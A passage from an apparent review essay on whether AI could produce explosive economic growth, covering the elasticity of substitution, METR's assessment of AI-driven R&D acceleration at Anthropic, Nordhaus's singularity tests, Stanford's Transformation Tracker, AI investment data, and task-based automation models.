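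Jaffe and Sherburn nevertheless put their trend into a forecasting model, which they call a naive extrapolation. With the trend included, the probability that improving judgement alone sustains an acceleration rises from 51% to 88%. The calculation multiplies judgement by computing power, so a low σ between the two can't limit the effect of better judgement.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Estimates range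 from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If computing power for research had stayed the same, these figures would set a minimum for σ. AI's contribution alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and computing, even unlimited labour couldn't produce that speed-up unless σ was at least 0.46. With the lowest estimate of the pace, the minimum drops to 0.1.

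Computing power for research probably increased. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but computing for experiments is separate from computing for training. Tadepalli's formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace alone, but only twofold if computing also doubled. On this account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The formula assumes σ = 1, so it can't be used to test whether computing is a bottleneck, though Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on it.

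If Anthropic expanded research computing alongside AI labour, one would expect no visible bottleneck even if the two were strong complements. METR's finding is therefore informative about the next year at a company that keeps buying chips, but much less informative about an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce to study substitution within research labour. If coding and other research work had to be done in fixed proportions, and coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. A larger increase would mean that the proportions can change, or that much of the extra code has little value. In either case, the amount of code doesn't measure how well researchers can do without experiments.

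AI companies have better data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power any AI company uses to run AI systems as researchers. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how the ratio of research labour to experiments has changed, which is the first step in estimating σ.

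## Tests for an approaching economic singularity

AI companies keep their most useful research data private, but if AI were about to speed up economy-wide growth, public statistics should eventually show it. The Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which statistics to watch. He defines an economic singularity as a point after which growth rises rapidly because information technology replaces other inputs, and for practical purposes he dates it to when growth passes 20% a year.

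Nordhaus circulated a first draft of his paper in 2015 and a revised draft in January 2017, and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021. He concluded in all three versions that the singularity is not near. In the published introduction, he calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings. The test results in the 2017 draft use data that end between 2012 and 2015, at least seven years before ChatGPT.

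### Substitution by consumers and by producers

If the elasticity of substitution between products is above one, the Baumol effect works in reverse, and growth speeds up as consumers spend more on products that are improving quickly. In Nordhaus's example, computers made up about 2% of American consumer spending in 2000 and were getting 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share grows by about 2.5% a year and reaches 2.6% after a decade, which is roughly what happened. This increase in share adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth by the end of the decade. Even if computers made up all spending, growth could not exceed the rate at which computers improve.

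Substitution in production has no such limit, because firms can use the output of information capital to make more information capital. Nordhaus's model has one product, which people can consume or turn into capital:

Y = F(A·K, L)

growth of K = s·(Y/K) − δ

growth of Y = α·(growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α)·(growth of L)

K is information capital, A is its productivity, and L is labour and everything else. The economy saves a share s of its output, a share δ of capital wears out each year, and α is capital's share of income. A grows at a constant rate h.

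What happens next depends on σ:

- If σ is below one, α shrinks towards zero and output per person eventually stops growing.
- If σ equals one, α is constant and growth settles at h·α/(1 − α) plus the growth of labour. With h = 10% and α = 35%, that is 5.4% a year for a constant workforce.
- If σ is above one, α approaches 100% and labour stops mattering for output, which becomes proportional to A·K. The growth rate approaches h − δ + s·c·e^(ht), where c is a constant.

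The last term in that expression doubles about every seven years when h is 10%. Better machines produce more output, and the economy turns part of that output into more machines, which are better still. Growth therefore keeps accelerating even though technology improves at a steady pace.

In these equations, output is finite at every date. In some other models, including the faster simulations of Jones and Tonetti, output reaches infinity by a particular year. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish between these two kinds of singularity.

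### Seventy years to take-off

Nordhaus simulates the model with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and σ = 1.25. Growth takes off after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages are growing by 200% a year. The table shows the same model with illustrative starting values: capital receives 30% of income, the capital stock is worth three years of output, the economy saves 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

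| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth (% a year) | Wage growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 42% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 58% | 11 | 8.6 |
| 60 | 77% | 22 | 18 |
| 80 | 95% | 64 | 51 |

The final acceleration is gentler than in Nordhaus's run, but the path is similar. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share is about 75%. In Nordhaus's run it does so when the share is about 80%, and he uses that share as a threshold in two of his tests.

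With a constant workforce, wages rise 1/σ times as fast as output, so they grow quickly even as labour's share of income disappears. This result assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital can perfectly replace one group of workers but not another. The wages of the replaceable group then fall with the price of information capital. His historical example is the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who could add long columns of figures at great speed. Employers paid well for this skill until calculating machines arrived.

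### The test on consumer spending

To test the demand side, Nordhaus used American data on 89 categories of consumer spending. He regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. If consumers have CES preferences, the coefficient is 1 − σ, so a positive coefficient means the categories are complements.

For 1929 to 2012 the coefficient is 0.44, which implies a σ of 0.56. Only 48 categories have data for the whole period. When Nordhaus pools four shorter periods, he gets a coefficient of 0.19, which implies a σ of 0.81. Both coefficients are only just significantly different from zero, in line with his earlier study of industries.

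However, the evidence for complements comes mostly from the two decades after the Second World War. For 1990 to 2013, the coefficient is −0.17, which implies a σ of about 1.17, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of one. The information technology categories are inconclusive. Internet access grew enormously as a share of total spending while its price fell only moderately, probably more because a new product was spreading than because of substitution. Video equipment became much cheaper, and its share of spending fell.

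Nordhaus calculates that changes in the composition of consumer spending have lowered total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so they have not caused growth to accelerate.

### Nordhaus's own estimates of σ

The first of the six supply-side tests is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Nordhaus estimates this elasticity for American non-farm businesses, using the link between income shares and capital per worker. He varies the period, the assumption about technology, and whether the regression allows for errors that persist from one year to the next.

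| Period | Neutral progress | Neutral progress, persistent errors | Steadily biased progress | Steadily biased progress, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08* | 1.12 | 0.66* | 0.75 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.48* | 0.54* |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19* | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

*An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from one at the 5% level.*

Seven of the twelve estimates are not statistically different from one. All six that allow for biased technological progress are below one, while four of the six that assume neutral progress are above it. The results therefore depend largely on this assumption, as in the wider literature on capital and labour. Nordhaus rates the test "ambiguous", but many later studies that allow for biased progress find values below one, so his rating overstates the support for the singularity hypothesis.

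For information capital, Nordhaus compares changes in the price of each type of capital with changes in its share of the total capital stock. This gives elasticities of 1.14 for computers and 2.55 for software between 1965 and 2015, and 0.60 and 1.25 between 2000 and 2015. These numbers deserve little weight because they measure substitution between kinds of capital rather than between computers and people, and because the method assumes that prices cause every change in share. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 387 for research and development in the 1990s. More careful estimates for software fall on both sides of one.

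### The other supply-side tests

The remaining five tests look for consequences of the model in national statistics. The table gives all six results from the 2017 draft.

| Test | Evidence | Result | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above one | Estimates from 0.48 to 1.27 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
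| Capital's share of income rising | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–1990, 1.2% in 1990–2000 and 0.2% in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive | More than a century away |
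| Hidden productivity growth outside the technology industries | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

Nordhaus counts all income other than employees' pay as capital income. This includes depreciation, the earnings of the self-employed and the value of living in one's own home, so he considers the measured rise an upper bound. Extending it in a straight line to the 80% threshold gives a date of 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the sample. (The draft's summary table puts it at 100 years, with the same margin.)

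The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss the gains from digital technology. If statisticians underestimated how fast computers improve, measured productivity growth would speed up in industries that use them, such as airlines and steelmaking. Nordhaus found no such pattern. Between 1987 and 2014, productivity grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics and by 2.7% in air transport, the next fastest industry, and growth was slowing even in computers.

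This method can't detect gains in products that consumers buy directly. Nordhaus says that these products make up about 2.5% of GDP, and that underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower measured growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points. That would be a noticeable part of recent productivity growth, but a constant error would not hide an acceleration.

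In the earlier version of his paper, Nordhaus also looked for rapidly falling capital prices and accelerating wages, but found neither. Real wages in the American economy grew by 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013, down from 2.0% in the 1990s. He later replaced these two tests with tests of the elasticity and hidden productivity growth.

### What a negative result rules out

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the 2015 draft, the economist Robin Hanson emphasised that the data had the opposite sign to four of the model's six predictions. He added that the best estimates of σ are below one. Hanson left open the possibility of a singularity. He called the paper a good standard for future work and asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fits the data better.

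The data are strong evidence against the simulated version of the model, in which all capital improves by 10% a year. Growth in that version rises from 3.5% to 6.0% in the first 20 years, and American statistics would have shown it. But information technology receives only about 3% of business income. If information capital starts with 3% of income instead of 30%, its share takes more than 150 years to reach 80% under the same equations. Its contribution to annual growth rises from 0.3 percentage points to only 0.9 over the first 50 years, which would be hard to see among normal fluctuations in productivity. An economy could therefore be on Nordhaus's path to a singularity and still fail the productivity test for decades.

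The extrapolated dates also depend heavily on how the trend is extended. In the simulation with a 30% starting share, capital's share rises by 0.54 points a year in the first decade, close to the American trend since 2000. A straight line from the end of that decade would put the 80% threshold 82 years away, but the model reaches it in 53. The choice matters even more for information capital. Its share of the capital stock reaches 80% around 2150 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, but takes more than 650 years if it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points. Nordhaus also takes the 80% threshold from capital's share of income and applies it to the composition of the capital stock, which is a different quantity.

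A more basic limitation is that growth can explode even if σ does not exceed one, because in the task model the bottleneck disappears once machines can do every task. Nordhaus makes a similar point with aircraft: going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. He suggests that machines able to automate tasks by themselves would differ from earlier technology in this way. Statistics from the years with one pilot would be little help in predicting the move to none. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, explosive and non-explosive paths look alike for about 75 years.

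The positive results are just as hard to interpret. Profits, house prices, accounting changes and automation can all raise capital's measured share of income even when σ is below one. So although the share should rise before a singularity, it should also rise in many economies that never have one.

In an online discussion of the published article, one commenter said that such economic evidence might justify putting the probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, while leaving a meaningful chance that it comes soon. He argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so roughly 40 years of slow growth are a reason to expect a further delay of perhaps 20 to 40 years. He also objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly short run of data and on strong assumptions about how technology affects production. Models that extrapolate the growth of world output over a much longer period make fewer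 such assumptions, though they offer less explanation of why growth would accelerate.

### Stanford's monthly tracker

Nordhaus wanted his tests to become a regularly updated scoreboard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Transformation Tracker, now provides one, with monthly updates on 12 American indicators. Three of the indicators are Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock.

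The lab drops the elasticity of substitution because up-to-date, consistent estimates are difficult to maintain and interpret. It also drops hidden productivity growth for lack of regular data, although it plans to add a measure later. Finally, it drops the ratio of capital to output, which could rise or fall on the way to a singularity depending on whether capital is adjusted for quality. In the simulation with a 30% starting share, capital adjusted for quality grows fivefold relative to output in 20 years. Without the adjustment, the ratio falls by 28%, because each unit of capital produces more.

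The lab added a measure of the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to owners of capital, including capital used throughout the supply chain. If this share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be producing electronics without human labour at any stage. This is the statistic closest to the mechanism behind explosive growth, in which machines build more machines. For electronics, it has been flat or slightly falling.

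For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data, typically from 1997 to 2019, and accounts for the tendency of one period's deviation from the trend to carry over into the next. It then simulates how the indicator might have moved after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010. An actual value above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% counts as strong evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

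The update of 1 July 2026 gave these readings:

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; capital's share of spending on electronics through the supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
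| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of fixed assets |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. An earlier version of its page, then called the Takeoff Tracker, had seven neutral readings and three mild ones. The only difference now is that real interest rates have moved from neutral to mild.

Six readings show mild or strong evidence, whereas two or three would be expected by chance if the indicators were independent and nothing had changed since 2010. But the indicators are not independent, since three of them concern the shares of software, research and information equipment in the capital stock. Because the lab holds each trend flat at its 2010 level, a series that has risen steadily since well before modern AI can count as strong evidence. A "strong" reading therefore does not imply a recent break, and both strong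 readings come from series that the lab describes as continuing their historical upward trend. The lab chose this baseline because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence in itself.

All three measures of growth are neutral, which is good evidence that a large acceleration had not begun by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about the following few years, because the lab chose indicators that measure economic effects directly and left out more speculative ones that might change earlier.

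### Expectations behind AI investment

Companies have to invest before they can produce, so their spending is evidence of the growth they expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' figures imply about $755 billion for 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP. Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

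Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest until the last dollar just pays for itself. In their model, the capital an AI company wants is proportional to its productivity, so a jump in investment shows how much more productive the company expects to become. They conclude that the spending projected up to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7.

They then allow for two more jumps of the same size, each with a probability of 50%. Their results are close to what one gets by starting with an AI sector that makes up about 3% of the economy and multiplying its output by 2.7 each time:

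| Further jumps | Probability | Approximate addition to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 58% |

*The first and last additions match the range in the paper's abstract; the middle one and the probabilities follow from the assumptions.*

Wachter and Wachter call the last case the singularity, although their introduction gives its extra growth as about 40 percentage points, not 58. Even 58 points over four years is about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but is below Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

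These are the expectations that would justify the investment, and companies can be wrong. Many of the inputs are also uncertain. None of the five companies had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated the $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and capacity targets. The 2022 baseline includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If AI made up less of that baseline, the implied jump in productivity would be larger.

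Their results also help explain why interest rates are hard to interpret. The Stanford lab expects real interest rates to rise before explosive growth, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and because capital earns a higher return. Nordhaus's 2017 draft has them falling to zero, which does not fit his own growth model, where each unit of capital becomes more productive. Wachter and Wachter find that the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, even with expected long-term growth of around 7% a year. The future in their model is so uncertain that investors also want more safe assets, which holds the rate down. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points instead. Interest rates could therefore stay nearly normal even when investors expect growth to accelerate substantially.

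The model leaves out much of what the elasticity of substitution measures. Its AI companies can sell any amount of output at the same price, as if AI services were perfect substitutes for everything else. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI and the physical economy may be complements, but they represent this only through the chance that further jumps never arrive. If σ were below one and AI did only a fixed set of tasks, better AI would reduce the AI sector's share of income, and its companies as a group would have little reason to invest so heavily. Their spending suggests that they expect AI to take on many new tasks or to replace other inputs easily. But each company might be investing mainly to win customers from the other four, which would add much less to growth.

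## The dispute over applying past estimates to AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) found that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about the pace of AI progress.

One point of dispute is whether elasticities measured on older machines apply to AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI and population ageing, treats perfect substitution between AI and labour as unrealistic because it would require an elasticity far above existing estimates. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, notes that such estimates are for traditional capital, not AI.

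### Machines that can do every task

Most machines so far have done only part of a job. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel observe in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a hammer needs someone to hold it, so extra hammers are worth little without more people to use them. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour reflect this dependence. If machines could also do everything a carpenter does, using more of them would no longer require more people. Trammell and Korinek accept that the elasticity is at most one today. They see the central question as whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. Past data contain no example of this because no past machine could do it.

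Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out what would happen if firms could build AI workers the way they build machines. In one of their models, technology never improves, yet the economy grows by more than 30% a year if it saves 20% of its output and an AI worker costs less than about $15,000 to build. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain cost about that much in 2023. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is also possible, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Growth in this model depends on the price of an AI worker, and the model does not use past estimates of σ.

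Defenders of low elasticities can reply that the task model already allows for such machines. Jones and Tonetti use their elasticity of 0.3 only for substitution between tasks, and the bottleneck disappears at any σ once machines do every task. The objection is therefore decisive against putting an old capital–labour estimate into a formula whose two inputs are AI and labour. When applied to the task model, it becomes a disagreement about which tasks AI will do and when, which estimates of the elasticity can't resolve.

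The cross-task elasticity matters as long as people still do some tasks, and the critics also use past estimates for it. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a review of American capital–labour estimates and apply it to tasks. At 0.5, nearly free automation of 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold if all the freed inputs move to the other 10%. They write that values below about a third would prevent such large increases but are perhaps too low to be plausible. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is below that threshold.

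Capital–labour estimates are probably an upper limit on the cross-task elasticity, so Erdil and Besiroglu's range is likely too high. But with an elasticity of 0.3, the same automation would still raise output 27-fold, which is 18% growth a year if the automation takes two decades.

A low elasticity also delays the gains more than it prevents them. Suppose automation makes each task 100 times cheaper, and inputs move freely between tasks. If a share f of tasks is not yet automated, output relative to the start is

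[(1 − f)·100^(σ−1) + f]^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 17 | 28 |
| 99% | 73 | 84 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

With σ = 0.3, if firms automated 1% of the original tasks each year, output would grow by 1.9% a year for the first fifty years and by 36% in the last year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar calculation to argue that slow automation doesn't rule out explosive growth, as long as all tasks are eventually automated.

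### When machines multiply a thousandfold

Most estimates of σ come from modest changes in prices and quantities. In Young's data for American industries, wages rose by about a third relative to the rental price of capital over 34 years, and capital per worker rose by less than 80%. Forecasts about AI often involve inputs that grow a thousandfold. The CES formula gives an answer for such cases only because it assumes that σ stays the same.

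Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour changes as capital accumulates. Firms can use capital either as equipment for people to work with or as robots that replace people. At first robots cost too much relative to wages, so nobody builds any. As equipment accumulates, wages rise until robots become worthwhile. From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin.

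Their version starts with an elasticity of one. The same idea also works with a starting elasticity of 0.5:

Y = 1/[0.5/E + 0.5/(L + θ·R)], where E + R = K

E is equipment, R is robots, and θ is the amount of human work that one unit of capital does when used as a robot. An extra unit of equipment adds 0.5·(Y/E)² to output, and the first robot adds θ·0.5·(Y/L)². These gains are equal when there are 1/√θ units of equipment per worker, so with θ = 0.01 firms start to build robots when capital per worker passes 10. The table compares this economy with one in which robots are impossible.

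| Capital per worker | Output without robots | Output with robots possible | Labour's share without robots | Labour's share with robots possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 91% | 91% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 18 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 167 | almost 100% | 1% |

An economist with perfect data up to a capital–labour ratio of 10 would estimate σ = 0.5 in both economies. Labour's share would be rising in both, so neither would show any sign of an approaching change. But at a ratio of 1,000, one economy produces nine times as much as the other.

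Better robots make the change happen sooner. If θ rises from 0.01 to 1, robots are worth building at the starting ratio of one, before any capital has accumulated. Progress in AI is more like a rise in θ than growth in ordinary equipment. Comparing what a person and a machine cost for the same job would give economists more warning than better estimates of σ.

This example doesn't show that σ will rise, because a function in which it falls is just as easy to write down. In the accounting and bricklaying example from the debate over Barnett's estimate, the elasticity started at about 10 and a bottleneck appeared later. Computing also provides evidence over a much wider range than most inputs do. It has become millions of times more plentiful, and its income share has recently fallen. The objection is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts in either direction for a thousandfold change,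 but it isn't by itself a reason to expect faster growth.

### How new techniques raise the elasticity

Houthakker showed in 1955 that differences between plants can give an economy an elasticity of one even when every plant uses fixed proportions. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2005) applies similar mathematics to ideas. A firm may have little room to substitute within its current technique, but over time it can choose from a growing collection of techniques.

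In the simplest case, each technique produces b units of output per machine and a units per worker, in fixed proportions. To produce at least y, it needs b to be at least y/K and a to be at least y/L. Suppose that a and b are unrelated and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which very high values are rare but never run out. The chance that a new technique is good enough is then proportional to (K/y)^β·(L/y)^α, where α and β measure how rare the high values are. With N techniques to choose from, the best one gives roughly

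y = constant·(N·K^β·L^α)^(1/(α+β))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so the long-run elasticity is one although each technique has an elasticity of zero. If α and β are equal, a thousandfold increase in machines raises output 32-fold once firms have chosen new techniques. With a constant elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, output would only double.

The long-run elasticity of one depends on the assumed distribution. The 32-fold gain requires a technique that produces 32 times as much per worker, and assuming a Pareto distribution guarantees that such a technique exists. In *A New Class of Production Functions*, Growiec (2006) lets the two productivities of a technique be related and derives a wider family of functions that includes both Cobb-Douglas and CES. A long-run elasticity of one is therefore a special case. Even with an elasticity of one, growth in Nordhaus's model settles at a constant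 rate and doesn't explode.

New techniques also take time to spread. In a talk that the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), Jones says that electricity and computers needed complementary changes, such as new factory layouts, and took decades to raise output noticeably. A low short-run elasticity could limit the gains from AI for many years even if the long-run value is much higher. AI might speed up the redesign of factories and offices, but nobody has estimated by how much.

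*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the related criticism that estimates for individual occupations treat substitution as a fixed property of technology, when it also depends on how firms organise work. This seems right, and it suggests using a higher elasticity for 2060 than for 2030, though it is hard to say how much higher. Oberfield and Raval's estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 already allow for lasting differences in wages, but all their factories had access to roughly the same existing technology.

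### Whether the list of tasks is fixed

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes a fixed set of tasks. Bayesian Investor notes this but attributes the slow growth Jones and Tonetti find almost entirely to the low elasticity. In their historical data, the set of tasks left to humans shrinks by a steady percentage each year, so some tasks take decades to automate. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with this pattern about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The effect would hardly show in data that end between 2017 and 2023.

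Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that tasks such as repairing a computer or entering data into a spreadsheet haven't always existed, but they treat these as new procedures for old tasks. Each task can have many procedures, and firms use the cheapest. Inventing the spreadsheet is then equivalent to making machines better at keeping accounts, and the list of tasks stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti have a mathematical reason for this choice. If a firm spreads a fixed amount of input evenly over n equally important tasks, its output is proportional to n^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, doubling the number of necessary tasks cuts output to a quarter. Adding tasks only reduces output when tasks are complements, so a model that simply added them would make invention look harmful. They also tried adding new goods that need new tasks, and report that many of the predictions were the same.

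The formula also works in reverse, so removing half the tasks from the list would quadruple output. The new-procedures approach can represent this if the tasks are broad enough. For example, a shop that moves online still has to sell goods but no longer has to operate a till. The automated share that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT therefore depends on how broadly the tool defined each task. A list based on present methods could include human tasks that a redesigned business wouldn't need.

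Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that laws might also reserve some tasks for people by requiring human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, and that companies might keep people in charge of decisions if they can't trust AI systems to follow instructions. If people kept a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one third, even unlimited automation of the rest would raise output only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that such a limit could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they consider both numbers pessimistic.

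Bayesian Investor's main objection is that σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak links. The elasticity between human and automated tasks would then stop mattering, but the elasticity between machines and natural resources would matter instead. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%. At a 5% share, full automation raises the long-run growth rate about 13-fold if this second elasticity is one. If it is below one, output has a ceiling, which is 20 times its starting level for an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.6 times for 0.3.

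Trammell and Korinek think that such a hard limit is far off, because sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Using more of that energy would still take land, materials and time. So general-purpose robots could make the cross-task estimates irrelevant, and economists would then need an elasticity for which they have even less evidence.

### Bottlenecks as targets for automation

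When most tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the few that don't. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.3 and automated tasks 100 times cheaper, the 10% of tasks not automated account for 74% of spending. Cutting the cost of those tasks by 1% then raises output by about 0.74%, compared with 0.1% before automation. Because total output is also 17 times larger, the same cost reduction adds over a hundred times as much output as it would have before automation.

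*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti leave out the effect of such rewards on research. In their model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but in practice companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The post adds that some of the model's "structural" parameters, such as how past discoveries help researchers make new ones, may change as AI improves.

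A high reward for automating a task does not make it technically possible to automate. Healthcare, education and construction have been large and expensive for decades, so anyone who could automate them had a strong incentive to do so, yet their productivity has grown slowly. The historical automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's calibration already reflects such incentives.

But the incentives were never as strong as they would be if nearly everything else became cheap. The lower σ is, the more valuable the last tasks become, so someone who assumes a very low elasticity has less reason to expect companies to keep automating those tasks at the historical pace. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation does speed up because a richer economy spends more on research, but the high value of the last tasks doesn't lead to extra research on them.

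### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks whether growth needs every kind of human work. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount or value of that work does too, and supplementary otherwise. He suggests that work such as producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science may be a bottleneck, while work such as hospitality, literature, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

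Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy therefore automates every bottleneck. If only people did some bottleneck work, its value would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Supplementary work might stay with people forever because its value never rises that far.

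If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A·(Q + Σ α_i·L_i)

Q is computing power, L_i is the number of people doing work of type i, α_i is the computing power needed to do one person's share of that work, and A is output per unit of computing power. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of limiting it. A worker is worth the computing power she saves, so wages stay positive while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The robot economy in the earlier table behaves the same way once its firms start to build robots.

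This result holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, whatever its elasticity of substitution. Restrepo's claim about inessential work requires a more specific function, in which σ varies and the value of some human work levels off while output keeps growing. In a CES function with any finite σ, no work is supplementary, because output can't grow without limit unless the amount or the value of every kind of work does too. Restrepo offers examples of supplementary work but no estimates.

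Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a conference response to Restrepo's paper, question several of its assumptions. They argue that computing power can't replace an athlete, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also doubt that doubling labour and computing power would double output when rare minerals are scarce. However, they show that Restrepo's argument only requires AI to do a set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit, rather than all work, as he assumes.

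Their objection about timing matters most for using past estimates. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain the cheaper choice for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's own figures also imply that the long run is many years away. He estimates that all computers together can do about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain 10^15 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would take 13 to 23 years to catch up. Until then, and perhaps for longer, people could still be doing bottleneck work, and the cross-task elasticity would still affect growth.

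### A hundred million times more computing power

Charles Jones presents the historical case for weak links in his 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet did not change that long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power available in the early 1970s, but, as Jones points out, its user is not 100 million times more productive.

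That comparison is good evidence against easy substitution, but weak evidence of how far below one the elasticity is. Suppose computers started with 3% of income and became 100 million times more powerful while doing the same tasks. With all other inputs fixed, output would rise by 1.3% at σ = 0.3, by 3% at 0.5, by 74% at 1 and 47-fold at 1.25. Even the 74% gain is only 1.1% a year over fifty years, which could be part of ordinary 2% growth, so the long stability of growth can't be used to choose between estimates of 0.3 and 0.9.

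Steady growth can also be explained without σ. In his San Francisco talk, Jones suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, so each great invention may only have kept growth from slowing. AI could be the next such invention and might sustain 2% growth for another fifty years. Trammell and Korinek reply that steady growth is itself a recent pattern, since growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. A sample that starts in 1870 leaves out that acceleration, which is the most relevant precedent for AI.

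Jones's argument is mostly about timing, and he doesn't use the historical record to rule out an acceleration. He considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise growth, and expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner than its benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

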